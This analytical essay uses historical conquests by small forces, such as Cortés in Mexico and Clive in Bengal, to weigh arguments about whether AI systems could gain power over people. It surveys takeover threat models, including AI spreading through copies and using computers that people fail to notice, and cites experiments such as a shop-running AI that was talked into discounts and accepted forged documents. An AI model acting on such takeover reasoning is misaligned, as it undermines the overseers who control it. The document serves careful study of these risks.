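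His third case is Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. The English East India Company's conquest of Bengal is a similar case involving an organisation. The population figures below are rough.

| Leader | Starting force | What it faced | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cortés | About 500 men and 13 horses | The Aztec Empire, with several million people | 1519–1521 |
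| Pizarro | 168 men and 67 horses | The Inca Empire, with perhaps 10 million people | 1532–1533 to reach the capital, 1572 to end resistance |
| Albuquerque | Usually about 1,000 men | The main ports of the Indian Ocean, which linked the world's richest regions | 1506–1515 |
| Robert Clive, for the East India Company | About 3,000 men | Bengal, with more than 20 million people | 1757–1765 |

### How the conquerors gained control

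Cortés nearly failed within months. He had defied his sponsor, the governor of Cuba, and scuttled his ships so that his men could not go home. On the way to the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, he attacked soldiers from Tlaxcala, an independent confederacy. According to HistoryNet, 50 of his 300 Spaniards died in the fighting that followed, most of the rest were wounded, and his porters could have carried ammunition for only 7 to 12 hours of hard combat. The Tlaxcalans could have defeated him by surrounding his camp. Instead, their council ended the war and allied with him because the Aztecs had been closing in on Tlaxcala for decades.

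Cortés then entered Tenochtitlan as a guest, took the emperor Moctezuma hostage and ruled through him for several months. The governor of Cuba sent a force twice the size of Cortés's to arrest him, but Cortés defeated it in a surprise attack and recruited the survivors. Meanwhile, the men he had left in the capital massacred nobles at a festival, and the city rose against them. The Spaniards fled to Tlaxcala with heavy losses. In May 1521 Cortés returned with about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 local allies, and the city fell in August.

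Pizarro arrived in Peru during a civil war between two sons of a dead emperor. The winner, Atahualpa, agreed to meet Pizarro at Cajamarca, where the Spaniards ambushed Atahualpa's mostly unarmed attendants and captured him. For eight months Atahualpa gave orders on Pizarro's behalf while his subjects collected a ransom in gold and silver. Pizarro killed him anyway, allied with Atahualpa's enemies and took the capital, Cuzco. He then ruled through another member of the royal family, Manco Inca. Manco later rebelled and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but could not retake Cuzco.

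Albuquerque wanted to control trade, which required ports but not whole countries. He took Goa in 1510 with the help of Timoji, a local sea captain, lost it within months and took it again that November. In 1511 he captured Malacca, on the route between India and China, with about 1,200 men. Kokotajlo dates the completion of the plan to 1513, which overstates what Albuquerque achieved. He failed to take Aden that year, so Portugal never closed the Red Sea, and by the middle of the century large amounts of pepper were again reaching Europe through it.

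In Bengal, Robert Clive of the East India Company made a secret agreement with bankers who wanted the ruler, or nawab, gone and with Mir Jafar, a commander in the nawab's army. At the battle of Plassey in 1757, Clive's 3,000 men faced about 50,000, but Mir Jafar kept much of that army out of the fight. The Company made Mir Jafar nawab and received £2.5 million, and Clive personally received another £234,000. After a much harder battle in 1764, the Mughal emperor granted the Company the right to collect Bengal's taxes. It used the revenue to hire more soldiers, and by the early nineteenth century it had an army of about 200,000.

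### Who did the fighting?

Spaniards made up about 1% of the army that besieged Tenochtitlan. Under Lanchester's square law, 1,000 Spaniards fighting alone would have had to be 6,400 times as effective, man for man, to match 80,000 Aztec warriors. With their allies, they may have had about as many fighters as the Aztecs.

Hassig, in *Mexico and the Spanish conquest*, therefore calls the conquest less a Spanish victory than a victory of Indians over other Indians, which the Spaniards exploited. Local soldiers also fought for the invaders in other conquests. Cañari, Huanca and Chachapoya soldiers helped Pizarro against Atahualpa's supporters, and 12,000 Andean warriors went with his partner Diego de Almagro to Chile in 1535, according to *The Tradition of the Apotheosis in Early Spanish America* (2024). At Plassey, in Bengal, about two thirds of Clive's men were Indian.

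The Spaniards still helped Tlaxcala far out of proportion to their numbers. Armies in Mexico fought in long lines, and the larger one usually won by outflanking the smaller. According to HistoryNet, Spanish guns and crossbows could break a line, and Tlaxcalan soldiers then poured through the gap. Breaking the line was the one step Tlaxcala had been unable to manage, but the few hundred Spaniards could not have exploited the gap on their own.

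If Tlaxcala did most of the fighting, it is puzzling that Spain ended up in charge. Kokotajlo asks why no local ruler exploited the Spaniards' quarrels to take power instead. This was probably partly because the allies distrusted one another, and many dealt with Cortés separately. Later landings also increased the number of Spaniards perhaps eightfold, although about half of them died. Kokotajlo is right that Spain used far less than its full strength, but its ships could keep bringing more men, and no Mexican army could attack Spain.

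### Would they have won without disease?

The most common objection to Kokotajlo's essay was that it neglected disease. Matthew Barnett argued that smallpox and other infections had wrecked American societies, so the Spaniards' weapons and skill mattered relatively little. The Inca civil war began after an epidemic, probably smallpox, killed the emperor and his heir.

Kokotajlo replied that disease played no part in Albuquerque's success. In Cortés's case, he argued, the disease killed allies as well as enemies, and even if the region had lost 90% of its strength, it would still have been 1,000 times the Spaniards' size instead of 10,000 times. Barnett answered that a society that loses 90% of its people has far less than a tenth of its former power, because nobody knows who is in command. Kokotajlo thought the losses at the time were closer to half.

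He added a caveat limiting the essay's claim to "times of chaos & disruption", then withdrew the caveat after reading three long histories. In *predictions questions about conquistadors*, where he graded his own earlier predictions, he put Cortés's chance of winning without disease above 10% and possibly above 50%. His main reason was that Cortés had already ruled Mexico through Moctezuma before smallpox arrived.

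But Cortés also lost Tenochtitlan before smallpox reached it, and recaptured it only afterwards. He could gain control without an epidemic, but he may not have been able to keep it. Smallpox killed Moctezuma's successor after less than three months in power. EBSCO's *Smallpox Kills Thousands of Indigenous Americans* considers it unlikely that Cortés's ships carried the disease, in which case he was lucky in the timing. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, Restall rejects the idea that a few Spaniards rapidly brought down great empires. He offers five factors instead, and SuperSummary reports that disease comes first among them.

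Bengal is better evidence for Kokotajlo's argument than the Portuguese ports are. The East India Company gained control of a large, populous country where the local diseases killed Europeans faster than Indians. This kind of conquest therefore does not require an epidemic among the local population, though the conquest of Mexico may have.

### Steel, horses and ships

Historians disagree about how much technology mattered. Camilla Townsend argues in *Burying the White Gods* (2003) that it was central, if technology includes ships, navigation and printing as well as weapons. Hennessy points out in *The Nature of the Conquest and the Conquistadors* (1993) that the advantage in weapons shrank once the surprise wore off. Cannons were slow and needed dry powder, and some Spaniards gave up metal armour for the Aztecs' padded cotton.

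From his reading, Kokotajlo ranked horses as the most important equipment, followed by steel armour, steel weapons and guns. He thought ships might rank higher in the case of Mexico, because Cortés had 13 boats built to fight on the lake around Tenochtitlan. To test how much equipment alone could achieve, he imagined Cortés giving all his equipment to 500 local warriors, training them and sailing away. He doubted they would have conquered Mexico.

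The same equipment achieved much less against people who had similar weapons. Subrahmanyam and Parker write in *Arms and the Asian* (2008) that 168 men with 67 horses could not have destroyed the Mughal Empire the way Pizarro's men brought down the Incas, because Asian armies had firearms and steel swords. The Portuguese in Asia relied on ships with heavy guns, which could attack one port at a time, and on fortresses that a small garrison could hold.

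The political scientist Jason Sharman goes further in *Myths of military revolution*. He argues that Europe's new ways of fighting hardly mattered overseas before the Industrial Revolution, and that Europeans expanded by finding local allies and deferring to powerful states. His argument fits the Portuguese in Asia well but seems too strong for Mexico, where the Tlaxcalans wanted the alliance largely because of Spanish weapons.

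### Experience more than intelligence

Kokotajlo thinks the conquerors also had better strategy and diplomacy, which he calls "cunning". He attributes this skill mainly to experience. Spain had already conquered the Canary Islands and several Caribbean islands, and the Portuguese had been raiding and building forts along the African coast for generations. He doesn't claim that the conquerors were born cleverer, since it would be a strange coincidence if one small part of Europe had produced so many exceptional commanders at once.

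Pizarro is the clearest example. He could not read, but he had spent decades in the Americas and talked to Cortés before setting out. The Incas apparently knew nothing of what had happened in Mexico. Atahualpa let Pizarro's 168 men through his defences and came to meet them almost unarmed, which was reasonable for someone who did not know that the Spanish had taken the Aztec emperor hostage.

The evidence from Mexico is more mixed. The Aztecs' scouts followed Cortés closely from the start. Kokotajlo predicted that the Aztecs would prove worse at diplomacy, but graded that prediction "unclear". Cortés misjudged Tlaxcala so badly that only its council's decision saved him. Townsend finds little evidence that the Aztecs ever seriously took the Spaniards for gods, and argues that they quickly recognised the gap in technology and responded intelligently.

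In these conquests, parties with very few resources overtook much richer ones, as Charlotte would have to overtake David. But their advantages were knowledge, equipment and a willingness to break promises, none of which requires a better mind. Someone very intelligent might be able to work out what Pizarro learned from experience, but the conquests cannot show whether that is possible, because nobody tried it.

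### Expeditions that failed

Three famous successes could be the lucky ones among many attempts. When someone asked Kokotajlo about failures after his talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he guessed that between half a dozen and a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. He added that there were no other empires like those of the Aztecs and Incas to conquer.

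Some of the failures had better men and equipment than the successes:

- **Pánfilo de Narváez**, who led the force sent to arrest Cortés, took about 300 men into Florida in 1528. Four survivors reached Mexico eight years later.
- **Pedro de Alvarado**, a veteran of the conquest of Mexico, brought 700 men to the Andes in 1534. Vergara and Quiroz (2024), in *Extending Conquest History*, report that nearly all of them went over to Pizarro and Almagro, who bought Alvarado off.
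- **The Welsers**, a German banking family, tried to build a colony in Venezuela from 1529 and had failed by 1546.
- **Hernando de Soto**, who had been with Pizarro at Cajamarca, landed in Florida in 1539 with about 600 men and more than 200 horses. He died three years later, and only about half of his men got out.

De Soto's expedition is the most informative of these cases, because he had more than three times as many men as Pizarro and had seen him capture Atahualpa. De Soto took chiefs hostage too, but each one commanded only a small territory, so he had to take another hostage in the next.

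Hennessy describes the same pattern across the continent. The centralised Aztec and Inca empires fell quickly, while peoples without a central ruler resisted for generations. In northern Mexico the Spaniards fought the nomadic Chichimecs for 40 years and ended the war only by conciliating them. In southern Chile the Mapuche, whom the Spaniards called Araucanians, learned to use horses and stayed independent until the 1880s.

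Strong states also beat European forces. The Portuguese and the Habsburgs spent huge sums and lost many lives in North Africa for very little gain, according to Asian Review of Books' *Empires of the Weak*. The East India Company went to war with the Mughal Empire in 1686, when the empire was near its height. The Company lost, paid a fine and asked for pardon. It conquered Bengal 70 years later, after the empire had broken up into rival states.

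Nobody seems to have a full list of expeditions by small forces, so any success rate would be a guess. The failures show that a few hundred experienced, well-armed men did not reliably conquer anything. To succeed, they needed a society with a strong central authority and serious divisions.

### Taking over a chain of command

In his talk, Kokotajlo describes military takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". A conqueror can start small, because each victory brings allies for the next battle, and people tend to join whoever they expect others to join. A force of 500 that doubles nine times grows to 256,000. If it has an 80% chance of surviving each doubling, its chance of surviving all nine is about 13%, so even a good strategy would usually fail.

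One reader of the talk compared this to an epidemic. Once an advantage is large enough to keep spreading, the size of the conquest depends mostly on how many people there are to conquer. Cortés ruled many more people than a minor conqueror because the Aztecs had already brought them under one system of tribute, not because he was that much more able.

The Spaniards kept that system and worked through local nobles, just as the Company at first left Bengal's tax collectors in place. Neither had to produce more food, weapons or soldiers than its opponents, because the same farmers and officials kept working and the conquerors received the proceeds. Companies today seldom get such a chance, because few governments depend on a private army to settle a dispute over who rules.

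This kind of control depends on other people granting it, so it can disappear suddenly. The Incas kept obeying Atahualpa while he was a prisoner, but the Aztecs stopped obeying Moctezuma and chose another ruler, which left Cortés with a worthless hostage. The conquerors' authority also came from governments at home, which could take it back. The Spanish crown took the government of Mexico away from Cortés within a few years, Albuquerque's king replaced him in 1515, and the British government took over the East India Company's territories in 1858.

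## AI systems: what carries over from people and organisations

An AI system starts with even less than Cortés had, since it owns nothing, holds no office and runs on computers that belong to someone else. Several well-known writers expect AI to surpass people at many tasks but disagree about how much power that would bring.

### Companies staffed by copies

Patel expects automated firms to "outcompete everyone else in normal capitalist ways". He doubts that a single AI will outthink everybody, because he believes power comes mostly from the authority and trust to get people to work together. His earlier essay *What fully automated firms will look like* argues that AI workers would have large advantages even if none were especially clever, because a company can copy them.

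He imagines Google replacing its 30,000 middle managers with copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The real Pichai knows only what he learns from reports and meetings. The copies could read every customer's message and every change to the code, then pass what they learned to a central AI that plans for the whole company. Google could also copy a team that works well together and assign the copies to a thousand projects at once.

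Copying AI systems would remove some of the limits on human organisations. In Kremer's O-ring model, one very careful worker adds little to a team of a hundred, but a team made up entirely of such workers is far more likely to succeed. Few employers can find a hundred such people, while an AI company needs only one good model and enough chips to run the copies. Good management could spread in the same way, because a company made of software could reproduce itself. In Mumbai, by contrast, the consultants' advice hardly reached other firms. Patel quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who suggests that excellent companies don't take over every market because they can't reproduce themselves.

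The economist Glen Weyl thinks corporations, governments and religions are already superintelligent, because they achieve things that individuals can't. One of his examples in Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025) is kaizen, a Japanese system in which factory workers learn enough about the whole process to improve their own part of it. Nobody can teach every worker everything about building a car, so managers have to guess which information matters most. If the workers were copies of one AI, managers would have to guess much less, because each copy would start with everything the original knew.

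But copies also share their mistakes, so extra copies help much less with improving a judgement than with getting more work done. In the formula for averaging forecasts, if the errors of any two copies have a correlation of 0.9, averaging a million copies makes the typical error only 5% smaller. For a million people whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging makes it 29% smaller.

Patel expects automated firms to grow much larger than today's, because copies of one AI could work together so easily. He doesn't think one firm will necessarily take over the whole economy. A firm learns from its profits and losses whether its plans are any good, and one that grew too large might no longer know what customers want. He gives this picture only a 25% chance of being roughly right. Tamay Besiroglu, who helped him develop it, told Patel in an interview that talking about an "intelligence explosion"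 is like calling the Industrial Revolution a horsepower explosion.

Even ordinary competition could change who runs the economy within a working lifetime. Suppose automated firms start with 1% of all output and grow by 30% a year, while everyone else grows by 3%. The automated firms would produce half of all output after about 20 years. If they doubled in size every year, it would take about seven years.

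A reader commenting on the website of Dwarkesh Patel's podcast objected that outcompeting people and outthinking them are nearly the same, since Amazon beats its rivals by thinking hard about things like its supply chain. That seems right about winning customers, but the two differ in who ends up in control, because an automated firm that wins every customer still belongs to its shareholders. Patel worries that the AI managers would know everything about the firm while the shareholders knew roughly nothing. The shareholders might then keep their dividends but lose any real say in how the firm is run.

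In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) criticise writers who expect AI to remove the faults of human institutions. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which published the essay, summarises it as denying that advanced AI promises a "truly post-human bureaucracy". Patel's firm needs something close to one, because if different copies began to pursue different departments' targets, it would have the same trouble coordinating as corporations have now.

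### A human with good advisers

Barak and Edelman compare a firm run entirely by AI with one whose human chief executive has AI advisers. They distinguish short-term goals from long-term ones. Designing a bridge is a short-term goal, because other people can judge the design before anyone builds it. Raising a country's income over a generation is a long-term goal, and nobody can judge the strategy with confidence until much later. Barak and Edelman accept that an AI with long-term goals may be possible. But they argue that to take control, it would have to beat people aided by powerful AI systems that have short-term goals, which is harder than beating people as they are now.

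They also think long-term goals are harder for AI to learn. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out sequences of actions and receives a reward if the result is good. Suppose each action has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end. A task of 100 actions then succeeds 37% of the time, which gives the system plenty of successes to learn from. A task of 1,000 actions succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts. A chess program can go back to an earlier position and try something else, but this isn't possible when running a company.

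This obstacle has proved smaller than it looked in 2022, when reinforcement learning had achieved little outside games. Developers have since used it to train models that reason through hard problems and work on software for hours. But they have relied heavily on tasks whose results a computer can check, such as writing programs and proofs, and it is still very hard for a model to practise ten-year business strategy.

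Barak and Edelman want an AI adviser to explain how each proposal would improve something people can measure, such as revenue. Checking an explanation is usually much easier than discovering it, which is why undergraduates can learn quantum mechanics. Barak and Edelman doubt that a sensible board would blindly trust an AI whose strategy had no such explanation.

A footnote in Barak and Edelman's essay contains a good reply to their argument. In the 1990s and 2000s, a person working with a chess engine could regularly beat an engine playing alone. Barak and Edelman know of no major tournament for such teams since engines became much stronger, presumably because the person no longer had anything to add. Human chief executives could become unnecessary in the same way, and a company whose board insisted on explanations might lose to one whose board didn't. Whether this happens depends on how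 closely running a company resembles chess.

### Limits outside the machine

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that most work is unlike chess. In *AI as Normal Technology*, slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan gives three reasons why people can't do better at a task. Chess players can't calculate enough moves, writers face limits inherent in writing, and medical researchers lack knowledge that they often have to get from experiments. A faster mind has an overwhelming advantage only at tasks limited by calculation.

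Narayanan and Kapoor call intelligence a "slippery" concept and divide it into capability and power (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). By power they mean the ability to modify one's environment. People have gained most of their power through tools, and Narayanan and Kapoor count AI as another tool. Like Barak and Edelman, they therefore compare AI with people who use AI.

Their guide to AI as Normal Technology (2025) argues that AI brings benefits and risks when people put it to use, not when a laboratory develops it. After a new capability appears, someone has to turn it into a product, people have to learn to use the product, and organisations have to change how they work. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason step by step, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day. Even if an AI improved its own design, these changes would still have to happen before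 it brought those benefits and risks. Kapoor similarly said on a Carnegie Endowment podcast that even capable systems need human and institutional choices before they have real power.

Persuasion's *Superintelligence Isn't Enough* describes a further, physical limit on what intelligence can do. Designers of new products have always had to build something, watch it fail and change the design, and the essay expresses doubt that simulation could replace this process at any level of intelligence.

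The most detailed reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that expects much faster progress. It points out that people often adopt AI without waiting for their institutions. Hospitals still have no good AI tools for predicting sepsis, but 76% of doctors in one study used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. The group also thinks that the only adopters that matter much are governments, armed forces and AI companies, and that the companies face few obstacles to using their own models.

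Narayanan and Kapoor consider such figures misleading. In an American Medical Association survey, most doctors used AI, but many of them used it for tasks such as transcribing notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis.

An AI's power depends less on how often people use it than on whether they ever overrule it. A doctor who asks an AI about a treatment still signs the prescription, but if she always agrees with the AI, she has in practice handed over the decision, even though no hospital approved the change.

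### A large enough gap

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares expect a conflict between people and superintelligent AI to be as one-sided as a chess game between a modern engine and a human champion. They also think people who build superhuman AI will lose control of it by default, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025).

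Yudkowsky and Soares's argument needs several premises. One is that AI progress doesn't stop at the human level. MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares leads, gives this as the underlying reason why AI is so dangerous. Another is that AI will end up with goals that conflict with what people want. On power, MIRI's *Why AI Safety?* holds that AI could become intelligent enough to have "a decisive advantage in arbitrary conflicts".

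A review in Lawfare replies that the book leaves three questions open, including whether a hostile AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity. *Superintelligence 8*, another of the reading-group summaries, reports a similar objection to Bostrom from the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who criticises the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power.

Chess is weaker evidence than Yudkowsky and Soares suggest, because both players normally start with the same pieces. Leela can give a strong player a rook and still win, but if it started with only a king and a pawn, any competent adult could beat it. People currently control the power stations, the armies and the computers that AI runs on, and chess results can't show whether that advantage is more like an extra rook or nearly all the pieces. On the other hand, a chess player can gain a new rook only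 by promoting a pawn, whereas Yudkowsky thinks intelligence can produce the guns and money it lacks.

AI might not need to be cleverer than people to defeat them. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AI at merely human level could do so by quickly coming to rival humanity in numbers and resources. The essay compares this to a huge and fast-growing population of skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down our civilisation over the internet. The evidence that clever people seldom become powerful is irrelevant to this argument, because the argument relies on numbers, as Lanchester's square law does. But the copies of the AI would need computers, which people would have to supply or fail to notice them using.

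AI could also gain power without people losing any. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales mostly assumes that AI systems will gain substantial power and asks whether humans would be disempowered as a result. The answer depends partly on the kind of power. An AI that learned to cure a disease could do something new without taking power from anyone, but a country can have only one head of government, so an AI in that office would keep people out of it.

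### How far evidence about people applies

Most of the evidence about people comes from individuals with one body, one career and ability within the ordinary human range. AI systems differ in ways that could make them much more or much less powerful than this evidence suggests.

| Finding about people | Why AI might gain more | Why AI might gain less |
|---|---|---|
| Most very able people never run a large organisation | Copies can try thousands of careers at once | An AI can't own the company or keep the salary |
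| One brilliant employee adds little to a large firm | The firm can give every job to its best model | Copies make the same mistakes |
| Innovators keep little of the value they create | A company can keep its AI secret and sell only the results | The profit goes to the company |
| Small forces sometimes took over whole empires | Many organisations now send orders and payments through software | An AI has no home country to send reinforcements |

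AI can also combine skills that people rarely have together. A reader of Patel's essay suggests that one system could have a great physicist's understanding and a successful politician's feel for people. If the two abilities were unrelated, only about one person in 550,000 would be three standard deviations above average in both. If one model had both, every copy of it would too. Patel's remark that the physicists are not running the world is therefore weaker evidence about AI, because the physicists he has in mind mostly lack the politician's skills.

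The law is the main difference that gives AI systems less power than people. In 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella as minister for public procurement, but the decree made Rama responsible for it. Rama holds the power that goes with the title and can presumably switch Diella off. As long as owners and officials can switch an AI off, making it more capable mainly adds to their power. Yudkowsky and Soares expect this to change at some point, and human careers provide almost no evidence about when.

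### Forecasting against the best people

Some of these disagreements lead to testable predictions. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events, especially if the humans worked in teams with simple tools. They think such forecasters are already nearly as accurate as possible, because the remaining error comes from chance.

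The AI Futures Project agrees that some error is unavoidable but sees no reason why the limit should be at the human level. It argues that in 1980 people would have thought professional pundits were the best possible forecasters. By 2010 they would have chosen individual superforecasters, and by 2020 teams of superforecasters.

In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). No AI had won it before. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) describes a harder test between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots, on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in spring 2026, but it had been 20 points a year before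 that.

The prediction has held so far, since the bots have matched a trained team but not beaten it. If the two stay level for several more seasons, Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that both are close to the limit, but if the bots pull ahead, the limit was higher than Narayanan and Kapoor thought. The comparison also has to specify which tools people may use. If professionals could copy the bots' forecasts, they would rarely do much worse than the bots, so almost no result could refute the prediction.

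The questions came from a four-month period, so the tie is weak evidence about decisions with consequences years away, where Barak and Edelman expect a better forecaster's advantage to disappear. The contests also measure capability rather than power. An accurate forecast may help someone make money or plan a campaign, but it gives them no control over the event.

### Freelance projects and small shops

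*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of AI agents' capability at paid work, using real freelance projects in fields such as design, architecture and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours. An agent succeeds if its work is judged at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3%, while two other leading models succeeded on about 21%.

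Successes can rise sixteenfold without the work becoming sixteen times as good. A project counts as a success only if it meets a fixed standard, so as quality improves, many projects can start to pass at about the same time. If the quality of an agent's work follows a bell curve, raising the success rate from 2.5% to 41.3% takes an improvement of about 1.7 standard deviations. But the success rate is what matters to a client, because a design that almost works may be worthless.

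The index doesn't measure income, because nobody paid the AI and real clients also care about trust and who will fix mistakes. It doesn't measure control either. If a freelancer used Claude to finish twice as many projects, the freelancer would receive the fees and Anthropic a subscription payment.

Experiments with small shops come closer to measuring income. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let a Claude model run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the model found suppliers, set prices and answered customers, but lost money. It sold metal cubes for less than they cost, and customers talked it into discounts.

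In a second phase later that year, with newer models and better tools, the shop mostly made money. Anthropic gave much of the credit to making the AI follow set procedures, such as checking costs before quoting a price. Adding an AI chief executive to supervise the shopkeeper helped much less. The benefit from set procedures resembles the results from the Mumbai factories, where ordinary routines raised productivity without anyone becoming cleverer.

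*The Wall Street Journal* tried a version of the AI-run shop in its newsroom, where journalists persuaded the AI to give away nearly everything, including a PlayStation. Andon Labs then added an AI chief executive to enforce discipline. A journalist responded with forged documents in which a company board suspended the chief executive's authority, and the AI accepted them. The AI's power over the shop had been granted to it, and it couldn't tell who was entitled to take that power away.

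These models were much weaker than those of late 2026, so their losses are poor evidence about what AI could earn now. The forged documents suggest a more lasting problem. Anyone who holds granted power needs to know whose orders to follow, and an AI that receives all its information as text is easier to deceive about this than a manager who can check with a colleague in person.

### Changing people's minds

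An AI that could talk people into anything would not need to own property or hold office. Barak and Edelman are sceptical that an AI could do this, and point out that being far more intelligent than a dog doesn't help much in getting it to give up a bone. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests.

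In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues tested this with an online quiz. People earned money for correct answers while either a person or a Claude model tried to steer them towards an answer, which was sometimes wrong. The human persuaders could win bonuses for succeeding. People followed the AI's suggestions about 8 percentage points more often than the human persuaders', and those it steered towards wrong answers earned less. This counts against the prediction, but only a little, because the stakes were small and the human persuaders were not trained professionals.

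In a much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 AI models. Larger models changed people's opinions only slightly more. Using ten times as much computing to train a model added about 1.6 percentage points to its effect. Training a model specifically to persuade increased the effect by up to 51%, and better instructions by up to 27%. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

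At that rate, a model that used a thousand times as much computing would gain about 5 points, so persuasion rises far more slowly than computing. This is evidence that an AI wouldn't become irresistible just by growing larger, though a model with a better method might still be far more persuasive.

Both studies measure capability, and the larger one measures only the ability to change the opinions people report. Control would require people to keep acting on their new opinions while opponents tried to change them back. A reader of Patel's essay imagines an election in which only one candidate can speak to every voter individually. That candidate would have a great advantage, but AI lets every campaign that can afford the computing do the same, and the advantage disappears once the other side does it too.

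### Teams of agents

Evidence on how well AI systems work together is still limited. One example is the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Anthropic published in September 2026. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) reports that dozens of agents wrote the proof in 11 days under one researcher. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard had begun leading a similar human effort in 2024, with funding for five years. The agents presumably built on libraries of computer-checked mathematics that hundreds of volunteers had written.

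This result supports Patel's view that AI workers can coordinate well, at least when a job divides into many parts and a computer can check each one. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, which used far more agents, supports it too. Neither shows that agents could run a company, where people disagree about what counts as success and nobody can check most decisions on the same day.

The proof is evidence of the agents' capability, but it brought them no income or control. That capability may matter more for the power of the person directing them. A company that plans something harmful runs the risk that its staff will refuse. A single researcher who directs dozens of agents can do the work of a large team without a large team's consent. AI could therefore give a few people much more power even if it never gained any for itself. However, the researcher's power depended on Anthropic's permission to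 use its models and computers.
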